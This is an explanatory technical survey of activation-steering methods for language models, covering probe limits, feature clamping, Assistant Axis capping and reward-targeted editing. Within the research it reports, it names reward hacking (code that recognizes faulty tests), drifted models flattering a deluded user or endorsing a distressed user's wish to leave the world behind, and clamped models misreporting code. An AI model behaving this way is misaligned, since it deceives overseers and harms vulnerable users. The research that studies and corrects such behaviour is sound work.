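If α is 0.2, L is −1.39. The hidden states where W·x = −1.39 form a flat surface perpendicular to W, and those with acceptable scores lie on one side of it. With two limits, the allowed region lies between two parallel surfaces. Each layer has its own probe and therefore its own region, but the user states the range only once.

The toxicity probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers. The sentiment probes were more than 80% accurate, and the probes that distinguished English from Spanish were close to 100%. The toxicity and sentiment probes used 24,000 training texts, though 250 were enough for reasonable accuracy on toxicity in Llama. Because accuracy leveled off after the early layers, Cheng and colleagues steer only from about layer 8 onward.

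The same limit on a probe's score can require a large shift with one probe and a small shift with another that is equally accurate, because the score depends on the length of W. If a flat surface separates two classes perfectly, as it nearly does for languages, further training makes W longer without changing which texts the probe classifies correctly. A longer W moves the surface where the score is 0.01 closer to the midpoint between the classes.

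### The shortest correction

When a score is outside the range, LiSeCo looks for the shortest vector θ that brings W·x to the nearest limit:

W·(x + θ) = L

As with a feature-strength setpoint, the shortest shift lies along the measured direction, so θ is a multiple of W. Substituting cW for θ gives W·x + c|W|² = L, and therefore

θ = [(L − W·x) / |W|²]·W

Suppose W·x is 2, the squared length of W is 4, and the user allows a toxicity score of at most 0.2. The current score is 0.88, which is above the limit, so LiSeCo shifts the hidden state. The multiplier is (−1.39 − 2)/4, or about −0.85, so LiSeCo adds −0.85W. This lowers W·x by 3.39, from 2 to −1.39, which brings the score to 0.2. Since W has length 2, the hidden state moves about 1.69.

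A lower limit works the same way in reverse. With an allowed range of 0.05 to 0.2, a state with a score of 0.01 would get a shift of about +0.41W, while one with a score of 0.1 would get none.

This is the same shortest shift that Skifstad and colleagues use to define their error, except that the direction comes from a probe instead of a difference in means, and the setpoint applies only outside the range. Every state above the upper limit ends exactly on it, so scores of 0.88 and 0.99 both become 0.2. Fixed addition would have kept those two states distinct, but it would also have shifted states already inside the range, which LiSeCo leaves unchanged.

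Other work uses the one-sided version of the formula. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) calculates a steering strength for each prompt, so more toxic prompts get larger shifts. *RAPTOR* (2026) adopts that rule to reach a target probability with the smallest possible strength, which is zero if the state already meets the target.

The user could also limit the size of the shift and ask for the lowest toxicity score within that limit. Cheng and colleagues solve this version too, but have not tested it. The solution is again a fixed addition, because the shift always has the full permitted length and follows the probe's direction, whatever the current state.

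*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing the shortest shift, because ordinary length counts a change in every direction equally. It instead weights changes by the average squares and products of the coordinates of real activations. Suppose W is (1, 1), W·x has to fall by 10, and the two coordinates have average squares of 1 and 9 and an average product of 0. The shortest shift is (−5, −5), which has a weighted squared length of 25 + 9 × 25 = 250. A shift of (−9, −1) lowers W·x by the same amount, but its weighted squared length is only 81 + 9 × 1 = 90.

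### A separate problem for each layer

Each correction changes the input to later layers, so the best plan would choose all the corrections together. Cheng and colleagues first pose the problem as minimizing the sum of the corrections' squared lengths while keeping the score within range at every layer. The layers are too nonlinear for a closed-form solution, and a search could end on a plan that isn't the best. Working backward from the last layer, as the linear quadratic regulator does, would also require calculating gradients while the model generates text. They therefore ignore the connection between layers and find the shortest correction at each layer separately.

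LiSeCo still keeps the reading inside the range at every steered layer, because it measures the state that arrives there. But the corrections may be larger in total than necessary. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 2, the limit is 1 at both of two layers, and the second layer triples whatever it receives. Correcting each layer separately takes a shift of 1 at the first layer, which leaves 1. The second layer turns this into 3, which needs a shift of 2. The squares of the two shifts add up to 5. A shift of 1.5 at the first layer would leave 0.5, which the second layer would turn into 1.5, so the second shift would be only 0.5. The squares would then add up to 2.5.

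Cheng and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because small corrections are only meant to keep the text close to what the model would have written. Skifstad and colleagues, however, call the corrections reactive and say that the approximation leads to large perturbations that degrade performance. But their own controller balances closeness to its setpoint against the size of its corrections, whereas LiSeCo's range is a hard constraint.

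### Control of activations, steering of text

Cheng and colleagues use "control" for the hidden state, where the formula guarantees the result, and "steering" for the text, where the result depends on how the rest of the model responds.

To test control, they requested ranges 0.02 wide, from the bottom of the scale to the top, for toxicity, sentiment and language in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. After the corrections, the probe scores lay inside the requested range in every case. This confirms that the code implements the algebra correctly, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the same probe defines the range and measures the score.

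The real test is the generated text, which separate classifiers labeled. As the limit fell, so did the share of toxic, negative or English continuations in all three models. The limit could shift the text all the way from English to Spanish. It had less effect on sentiment and least on toxicity, and even the strictest limits left some toxic and negative text.

The limit can therefore be used to adjust how toxic the text is, but its value doesn't reliably predict the share of continuations that will be toxic. If the probes' probabilities were accurate for generated text, a limit of 0.1 would leave at most 10% of continuations toxic. In the first version's experiments, with Llama, Mistral and Pythia-6.9B, only Mistral's share of toxic continuations stayed within the limits. Mistral also had the highest rank correlation between probe scores and the outside classifier's scores, at 0.38, compared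 with 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia. Cheng and colleagues conclude that better probes give better steering. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models and from 25 to 37 prompts per model that had produced toxic text without steering.

### Comparisons with other methods

For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues allowed scores of at most 0.005. On sentiment, LiSeCo was about as good as Activation Transport and better than Activation Addition and prompting, in both tone and perplexity. It switched the output from English to Spanish almost perfectly, with the lowest perplexity of the methods. On toxicity, it was competitive but not clearly better than the others. In the first version, instruction-tuned models with a safety prompt gave the best combination of low toxicity and natural writing, although LiSeCo with a limit of 0.01 matched them on toxicity in Llama.

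LiSeCo has a clearer advantage on prompts that would have led to acceptable text anyway. It mostly leaves them alone, so the text stays about as natural as before. Prompting and Activation Addition made such text less natural, and Activation Transport did too, to a lesser extent. Checking every layer for a violation increased the time per token by between 8% and 17% in the first version's tests.

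Activation Addition was not tested at its best. Its vectors came from a single pair of words, such as "toxicity" and "kindness", and the search covered only three layers and six coefficients. Coefficients of 1 or more tended to produce repeated words. The prompting results are not strictly comparable with the others because Cheng and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the models for them, so they reflect extra training as well as the prompt.

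### What the guarantee covers

The first version describes LiSeCo as guaranteed "in probability". Here, "probability" means the probability that the probe assigns, not the chance that the guarantee holds. At each steered layer, the probe's score for the current hidden state is always inside the range right after the correction. Because LiSeCo measures the state during the run, this is true even for unusual prompts, which a guarantee about the average of a calibration set would not ensure.

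For the text to inherit the guarantee, the probe has to predict the text's score. An appendix to the later version gives a sufficient condition:

probe's score for x = score of the text that the rest of the model produces from x

If this equation holds for every possible hidden state x, keeping the probe's score in a range also keeps the text's score in that range. Cheng and colleagues call these assumptions strong and say they rarely hold in practice.

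A probe that is right 90% of the time fails the condition that its score equal the text's score, even on ordinary texts, and the corrections create hidden states unlike any it was trained on. A single hidden state also determines only the probabilities for the next token, while the score of a whole text depends on later tokens as well. For an upper limit, a weaker condition would be enough, namely that the text's score stays within the limit whenever the probe's score does. But a probe's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish this condition either, because the condition concerns corrected states.

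Cheng and colleagues steered from English to Spanish at one layer or at several, and their results show how much the probe's reading can differ from the language of the text. The table gives a separate classifier's average probability that the text was Spanish, with perplexity in parentheses.

| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 (10.6) | 0.46 (10.2) | 0.47 (16.2) |
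| Middle only | 0.78 (9.0) | 0.46 (11.1) | 0.57 (8.6) |
| Last only | 0.40 (8.6) | 0.45 (10.6) | 0.42 (7.8) |
| All before layer 8 | 0.80 (14.1) | 0.46 (10.7) | 0.76 (19.5) |
| Layer 8 onward | 0.99 (11.0) | 0.92 (10.6) | 0.99 (11.8) |
| All | 0.99 (21.5) | 0.96 (10.4) | 0.98 (41.8) |

In the third row, only the last layer is steered, so the probe's score is within range just before the model outputs its next word, and no later layer can undo the correction. The text was still Spanish less than half the time, so the output language must depend largely on directions at that layer that the probe doesn't measure. Steering from layer 8 onward works much better, perhaps because later layers can turn the earlier corrections into changes that affect the output.

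Other experiments also find a gap between a probe's reading and the model's behavior. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B is about to answer "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features, to remove groups of features. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not much to the model shifted the probe's reading by 24% of its size and reversed 6% of the answers. Removing features that mattered to both shifted the reading by only 5% but reversed 13% to 27% of the answers. In a medical test, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (−0.002).

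This gap is also why Cheng and colleagues don't promise an exact value for the text. Setting the lower and upper limits equal would turn the range into a single setpoint, and the formula would bring the probe's score exactly to it. But they found only that the text's score rises and falls with the limit, not that it equals the limit. They suggest that a property can be linearly readable without being exactly controllable along the same direction. Methods that aim for an exact score for the finished text, covered in a later section, have to measure the text itself.

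### Languages on the wrong side of the boundary

Failures are easy to see when the property being controlled is the output language. Given the opening "This flight is not the only option if you want", the steered Gemma model continued in English for more than a sentence before switching to Spanish with "vuelo de avión". Cheng and colleagues found more generally that LiSeCo works less well once a prompt already shows the unwanted property, and they recommend using it to prevent that property rather than correct it.

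They also tried the English-Spanish probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. On prompts of computer code, the average probability of Spanish was 0.89 in Llama and 0.93 in Mistral, and both models wrote Spanish comments in the code. In Gemma it fell to 0.29, from 0.91 on familiar text, and the model often wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this error. A probe trained on two languages divides all of hidden-state space between them, so the states of every other language also fall on one side or the other. Shifting a state out of the English region can therefore move it into French.

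Their study is the broadest test of LiSeCo, with eight models and twelve pairs among English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Each model received the beginning of a short story in one language and had to finish it in another. An ending counted as a success if it was in the right language, was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and was not too improbable under a simple statistical model of that language. LiSeCo did better than adding the difference in means in five models and worse in two, EuroLLM and Gemma-3, with no clear difference in the eighth. In EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked only when switching into English or from English to Spanish.

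LiSeCo also needed less tuning. With one limit for all models, it outperformed the difference in means in those five, even though Michaelov and colleagues chose the best layer for the difference in means separately in each model. But that limit was 10⁻⁸, the strictest they tried, which as a probability would mean a one in 100 million chance of the wrong language. In practice, the limit works as a strength coefficient, since 10⁻⁸ moves W·x to −18.4, while 0.1 moves it only to −2.2.

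The paper gives the logarithm as log(1/α − 1), but its definition of the score requires the negative of this, so anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the sign. In the worked example, the printed formula would bring the toxicity score to 0.8 instead of 0.2. The error probably didn't affect the paper's results, because its experiments used the existing LiSeCo code.

### Several limits and curved boundaries

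A user may want to limit toxicity and also protect private information, using a probe for each. If the two probes' directions overlap, correcting one score can push the other out of range, so enforcing the limits one at a time may leave one violated.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) learns many linear limits together, which enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. If a hidden state falls outside this region, the method adjusts it. With many faces, there is no longer a simple formula for the nearest allowed point, so the method has to search for it while the model generates text.

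*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows curved boundaries and avoids most of this search. It trains small neural networks whose output is positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones, then combines them into one function that is never higher than the lowest of them. If the combined value is positive, every limit holds. Because the combined value can be lower than the lowest output, it can be negative for a state that only just satisfies all the limits. At each new token, the method adjusts the hidden state's movement since the previous token by the smallest amount that satisfies a condition on the combined function. This steering step was 58 to 79 times faster than the polytope method's.

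Curved boundaries weaken the mathematical guarantee. LiSeCo's boundary is flat, so one shift lands exactly on it. BarrierSteer uses the boundary's slope at the current state, which approximates a curved surface well only near that state, so a finite step can miss. Tran and colleagues therefore assume that the approximation holds over each step. They also state that the guarantee depends on the networks having learned the intended safety property. LiSeCo's probe must meet the same condition for its score to reflect the text.

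## Holding a feature at a fixed value or above a minimum

LiSeCo users state the limits as probabilities. A limit can also be based on recordings of how strongly a feature activates when the model runs normally. In 2024, Anthropic researchers fixed features at multiples of their highest recorded values. A 2026 method instead keeps one feature at or above a level typical of normal runs.

### What a sparse autoencoder feature is

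Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which properties to look for. It learns a long list of directions, and it approximates each hidden state h by adding up a few of them in suitable amounts:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

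Here b is a constant vector, d₁ is the first feature's direction, and f₁ is its activity, which an encoder calculates from the hidden state. Activities are never negative, and most are zero because training penalizes total activity as well as error. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The sum of features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

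Researchers first find a feature, then work out what it stands for from the texts that activate it. One feature's highest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated on the bridge's name in other languages and on pictures of the bridge.

### Clamping at a multiple of the maximum

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues replaced its activity f with a chosen value c, left the other features and the error term alone, and passed the result to the later layers. This amounts to adding

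(c − f)·d

to the hidden state, which is the setpoint minus the measured value, times the feature's direction. They did this at every token.

They expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest activity on the autoencoder's training texts. If that maximum is 2, clamping at ten times the maximum sets c to 20. On a text unrelated to the feature, f is 0 and the clamp adds 20d. On a text where f reaches the maximum of 2, it adds 18d. The formula is closed loop, but at such a high setpoint the correction hardly depends on the measured f, so the clamp behaves much like adding a fixed vector.

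When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was held at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. With a feature for code errors at three times its maximum, Claude reported an error in correct code. With the same feature at minus five times its maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, it answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

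Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while a clamp raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the text typically broke down, for example into one endlessly repeated token. They mostly tried multiples of the maximum between −10 and 10, and the useful multiple differed from feature to feature. Although the maximum is measured, the multiple therefore has to be found by trial and error, like the coefficient in Inference-Time Intervention.

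Templeton and colleagues also compared clamping seven features with using steering vectors made from a handful of example texts. The vectors worked about as well as clamping in two cases and gave no useful steering in the other five. But the researchers had picked the seven features because clamping worked on them, and they note that vectors made from more examples might do as well as clamping or better.

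For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could try a version of Claude whose Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model brought up the bridge in answer to most questions, relevant or not. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The clamp affected the text broadly, although Anthropic's description of the intervention as "precise, surgical" is fair for the change to the hidden state. Most features should be absent most of the time, but a clamp holds a feature at one level throughout.

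### The Assistant Axis

Some properties should be present in every answer. One is the helpful "Assistant" character that chat models learn to play after their initial training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the same questions 1,200 times as itself, with a neutral instruction or none. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model fully played its role. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each answer's tokens and then over answers, and subtracted:

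Assistant Axis = average default state − average role-playing state

The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, with a separate direction for every layer. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and the default state lay close to one end of it. These roles therefore vary mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

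Adding a vector along the axis changed which character the model played. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### Drift in conversation

A model can also move away from the Assistant without steering, which is called persona drift. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. They tracked the average projection of each answer on the axis. The projection stayed in the Assistant's usual range in conversations about coding and mostly did so in those about writing. It fell much lower in therapy-like conversations about the user's emotional problems and in philosophical ones about whether AI systems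 are self-aware. The pattern appeared in all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

Where an answer falls on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a slow accumulation. The content of the user's message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice lowered it.

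A low projection makes harmful answers more likely but not certain. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, let it answer one harmless question and then asked a harmful one. The first answer's projection correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers that followed (absolute value 0.39–0.52). Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. At lower projections, the outcome depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

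### The capping rule

Activation capping is meant to correct this drift. At each chosen layer, for every token, it applies the rule

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h,v⟩ is another way of writing the feature strength v·h, and τ is the threshold. Despite the name, the rule sets a minimum.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold τ is 3. The state (2, 1) has a strength of 2. The minimum of 2 − 3 and 0 is −1, so the rule adds v once, giving (2.6, 1.8), which has a strength of exactly 3. The state (4, 2) has a strength of 4, so the minimum of 4 − 3 and 0 is 0 and the rule leaves the state unchanged.

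The correction is the same as LiSeCo's when only a lower limit is set, except that v comes from a difference in means and the limit is on a projection instead of a probability. Like LiSeCo's, the guarantee covers the feature's strength at that layer but not the generated text.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) use clearer names in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, calling a minimum a "floor" and reserving "cap" for a maximum. The table shows what each operation does to strengths of 2 and 4.

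| Operation | Strength of 2 becomes | Strength of 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Clamp at 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor at 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cap at 3 | 2 | 3 |

### Choosing the threshold

Lu and colleagues set τ using the 912,000 answers they had already collected, which included both default behavior and role-playing. For each layer, they calculated the projections on the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the threshold. They combined these with different sets of adjacent layers in Qwen and Llama and scored every combination on harmful answers and general ability. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off, and the best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once.

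Anyone repeating this needs to check which end the percentiles are counted from. Two of Lu and colleagues' remarks would make sense if they counted down from the Assistant end, instead of up from the role-playing end as is usual. First, they report that the average default answer also lies near the 25th percentile. That answer is close to the Assistant end of the range of roles, whereas the usual 25th percentile would be well towards the role-playing end. Second, they describe the 1st percentile as a stricter threshold than the 25th, but by the usual count it would be the loosest of the four. If they did count down, about three quarters of the calibration answers lie below the 25th-percentile floor, rather than a quarter.

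On this reading, the rule also intervenes more often than its description as a safeguard suggests. If the threshold is the average for default answers and these answers are spread evenly around it, about half of them fall below it, and the cap would correct them, mostly by small amounts.

A threshold can also be set by comparing examples of a behavior with other text, instead of using a percentile. Meek and colleagues did this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by unintended means, such as writing code that recognizes a faulty test and returns the answer the test expects. They derived a direction from passages in which Qwen3.5-27B had decided to hack and others in which it had declined to. They then plotted how strongly hacking and other reasoning projected onto this direction, and tried maximums that separated the two. A lower maximum changes more tokens and has a stronger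 effect. In their tests, capping at a single layer reduced hacking significantly without a comparable loss of coherence or ability. They also noticed that the projection was especially volatile shortly before a hack, which makes a maximum suitable because it cuts off brief spikes and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a different unit, the cosine between the hidden state and a direction for coherent English. It records hidden states while the model describes a concept and while the model acts it out, then sets the minimum midway between the tails of the two distributions.

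### Harmful answers and general ability

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time across the three models. The best settings reduced that rate by nearly 60%, which leaves about 26–35% of the answers harmful. The same questions without a character to play produced harmful answers only 0.5–4.5% of the time.

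General ability did not decline on the four benchmarks Lu and colleagues used: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8k for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly, but these gains are too small to mean much, since running the models with a different software library lowered scores by 2–3%. To choose among settings, the researchers added up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They also appear to have picked the best settings using the same prompts and benchmarks they report results on, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

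The evidence for longer conversations consists of case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong, this time with the cap on. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had originally told the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with the cap it hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

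Researchers or language models played the users in these cases. Because the replays used fixed messages, they also don't show how a real user would have reacted to the capped answers. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original answers were clearly harmful, not that the capped ones are the best possible for people at risk.

### One threshold, thirty-one languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated the axis and the threshold in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether the two fit Qwen's behavior in other languages. They translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions into 30 languages and built a separate axis for each language.

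The cosine between a language's axis and the English one averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling error explains little of this, since two independent English axes had a cosine of 0.969 and two Swahili ones 0.886. Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one, with an average cosine of 0.846 for the best-represented group and 0.577 for the least-represented.

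A shift along the English axis therefore raises the strength along the Swahili axis by 38% of the shift's length, compared with 91% for Spanish. These cosines come from layer 32, the middle of the model. The gap between well-represented and poorly represented languages narrows in later layers, where the cap operates, so the mismatch there is probably smaller.

The English threshold fits other languages even less well than the English direction does. Yoo and colleagues projected each language's average default state on the English axis at layers 46 to 53 and subtracted the English threshold. Only the English default state was above the threshold. The other 30 were below it, and the languages with the least text on the web were generally furthest below. An English cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary state in all 30 languages, and would generally alter it most in those with the least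 training text.

Yoo and colleagues measured where default states lie but did not apply the cap in other languages, so its effect on text in those languages is unknown. The extra push towards the English Assistant could make answers safer, since it is easier to get harmful answers from models in languages with little training text. It could also have no noticeable effect or make the writing worse.

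The nearest evidence comes from fixed additions, which Yoo and colleagues tested in nine languages with a prompt asking the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. Steering towards the Assistant at the highest coefficient reduced this to 22.9%, and the language's own axis and the English axis worked similarly well there. Steering away from the Assistant produced more harmful help with the language's own axis than with the English one, but only by 2.1 percentage points on average. The English direction therefore seems usable in other languages, and the threshold is more doubtful. But a fixed addition has no threshold, so this test can't show whether a floor would help or harm.

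The whole study also relies on prompts that a language model translated and no native speakers checked, and its judge models may be less accurate in some languages than in others. The main trends also appeared in Gemma and Llama, though less strongly in Llama.

### Normal behavior as the target

Lu and colleagues derive the target from a sample of the model's actual behavior, without stating how the model should behave. Whoever assembles the sample therefore also decides what the cap will enforce.

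The floor depends even on the mix of roles in the sample. Suppose the sample has 100 answers, of which 20 are Assistant-like with a strength of 10 and 80 are role-playing with a strength of 2. The 25th-highest strength, which sets the floor, is 2. If ten of the role-playing answers came from consultants instead of pirates and also had a strength of 10, the floor would rise to 10 although the model had not changed.

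The sample also determines what counts as a departure. The axis runs from the default to the average of all other characters, so an angel counts as a departure just as a demon does. Writing as a rough, ironic narrator for a novelist also lowers the projection. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-playing, where capping would be most likely to harm performance. In one somewhat reassuring case study, the capped Qwen was told to act as a broker of inside information. It still accepted the role, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused.

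The default is also not a settled standard. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. A floor preserves whatever traits that character ended up with, including flattery or evasiveness if the developer trained them in.

Meek and colleagues based the target on a list of principles they wrote against reward hacking. They recorded the model's hidden states when its reasoning cited the principles, then used a floor to keep the reasoning close to those states. Readers can inspect and dispute a written list more easily than an average of several hundred thousand answers, though the direction still depends on how the model interpreted the list.

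The question becomes practical when a developer sets thresholds for other languages, as Yoo and colleagues suggest may be necessary. A Swahili floor based on the model's Swahili answers would leave its usual behavior in Swahili mostly unchanged. But if that behavior is less safe than the model's English behavior, the floor would allow it to continue. Applying the English floor to Swahili would impose the higher safety standard, along with anything else that distinguishes the English Assistant.

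The Chinese axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any language well represented on the web. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen models decline or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They suggest that this kind of rule-following may be part of the Chinese Assistant, but they haven't tested this explanation. If they are right, a floor calibrated on ordinary Chinese answers would help preserve the censorship.

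## Aiming at a score for the finished text

Most users care about the text a model writes rather than its feature strengths or probe readings. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Pre-Control, a method that lets the user request scores for the finished answer, such as helpfulness 4 and complexity 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model, which is a language model trained to grade answers, assigns the scores.

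A reward model grades an answer once it is complete, but steering has to happen while the language model is still writing. Pre-Control uses a small network to predict the final score from the current hidden state, and shifts that state until the prediction matches the requested score.

### From maximizing a score to hitting one

The idea of steering by a predicted score comes from RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. They treat text generation as a system that changes state with every token, with the random choice of token as the disturbance. At each token, RE-Control adds a control signal u to the state. The signals should make the expected reward R as high as possible without growing too large:

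maximize E[R] − λ·(sum of |u|² over all tokens)

In practice, Kong and colleagues drop the second term and keep the signals small by limiting the number and size of the steps. They tested the method on requests for helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 rated Vicuna-7B's steered answers above the dataset's preferred answers 75.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% without steering and 64.3% with a fixed vector.

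A controller that maximizes a reward has no natural stopping point. When Kong and colleagues increased the number of steps, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while coherence and diversity dropped almost to zero.

Pre-Control replaces this objective with the squared distance to a target τ:

minimize E[(R − τ)²]

It first rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, so helpfulness 4 becomes a target of 1 and complexity 2 becomes 0.5. Overshooting now costs as much as falling short. The objective is also stricter than a request for the right average, which is what *Persona Dosing* (2026) aims for with a measured response curve, covered in the next section. The expected squared distance equals

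(average score − τ)² + variance of the scores

If half the answers score 0 and half score 1, their average exactly meets a target of 0.5, but their expected squared distance from the target is 0.25.

### Predicting the score of an unfinished answer

The predicting network is a value function, V. For a hidden state h, V(h) estimates the average score the answer would get if the unsteered model finished it. Zhang and colleagues trained V on one answer to each of about 10,000 general prompts, and a second value function on answers to 9,000 programming tasks. A public reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers.

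The simplest training method would label every hidden state in an answer with that answer's final score. Temporal-difference learning instead builds the label partly from the network's own predictions at later tokens, which should be more accurate because less of the answer is still undecided. In RE-Control, the label for each token is the prediction at the next one, and only the last token gets the actual score. Pre-Control mixes all the later predictions with the final score, using a decay factor of 0.9 to set their weights. For a token with two later predictions, V₁ and V₂, the label is

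0.1·V₁ + 0.09·V₂ + 0.81·(final score)

If the later predictions are 0.5 and 0.7 and the final score is 1, the label is 0.923. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's prediction and this label. With 100 later predictions, the final score's weight is only about 0.00003. The network therefore learns about early tokens mostly from its predictions at slightly later tokens, which in turn depend on predictions after them.

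The value function predicts an average score, whereas the objective concerns the score of each answer. Suppose the model is equally likely to finish an answer with a score of 0.2 or 0.8. The prediction is 0.5, so with a target of 0.5 the controller does nothing, although the answer will miss by 0.3 either way. The controller can still correct the answer later, once the text makes one of the two scores more likely.

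Pre-Control also edits the hidden state only after the last layer. Later tokens don't attend to that state, so an edit can affect the rest of the answer only by changing which token comes next. The edit may bring the predicted score to the target without changing a word. LiSeCo had a similarly weak effect when it steered only the last layer.

### One update by hand

At each token, Pre-Control repeats the update

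h ← h − α∇(V(h) − τ)²

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the squared error rises fastest, and α is the step size. Suppose the value function is linear, V(h) = w·h, with w = (0.3, 0.4), and the hidden state is (1, 1.25). The predicted score is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If the target is 0.5, the gradient is

2 × (0.8 − 0.5) × w = (0.18, 0.24)

With α = 1, the new state is (0.82, 1.01), and its predicted score is 0.246 + 0.404 = 0.65. The error has halved from 0.3 to 0.15, and each further update halves it again. An update multiplies the error by 1 − 2α|w|², so a step size of 2 would reach the target in one update, and a step size above 4 would make the error grow.

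RE-Control's update adds α∇V(h), which in this example is always (0.3, 0.4). One step raises the prediction from 0.8 to 1.05, above the top of the scale, and the next step raises it by the same amount. With a linear value function, maximizing the reward therefore means adding a fixed vector. Real value functions are curved, so the gradient changes from state to state.

Zhang and colleagues stop updating once the prediction stays within 0.0001 of the target, which makes the step size less important. When they varied it from 0.001 to 0.1, the success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0%. If the updates reach that tolerance, the prediction is almost exactly on target, so any large miss in the finished answer must come from a difference between the predicted score and the text's actual score.

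### Several targets at once

For several attributes, the value function predicts one score each, and the update reduces a weighted sum of squared errors:

w₁(V₁ − τ₁)² + w₂(V₂ − τ₂)² + …

The weights w₁ and w₂ say how much each attribute matters. Zhang and colleagues set them all to 1.

When the targets conflict, minimizing this sum produces a compromise. In the extreme case, two attributes always get the same predicted score, so no choice of weights can meet two different targets. If the user requests 1 for the first attribute and 0.4 for the second, equal weights lead to a score of 0.7, which misses both targets by 0.3. Tripling the first weight raises the score to 0.85, which misses the first target by 0.15 and the second by 0.45.

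Exact conflicts like this should be rare in a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, because five predictions can usually be adjusted separately unless their directions nearly coincide. The text is more restrictive, because a one-line answer can't explain a long program in detail, whatever the value function predicts.

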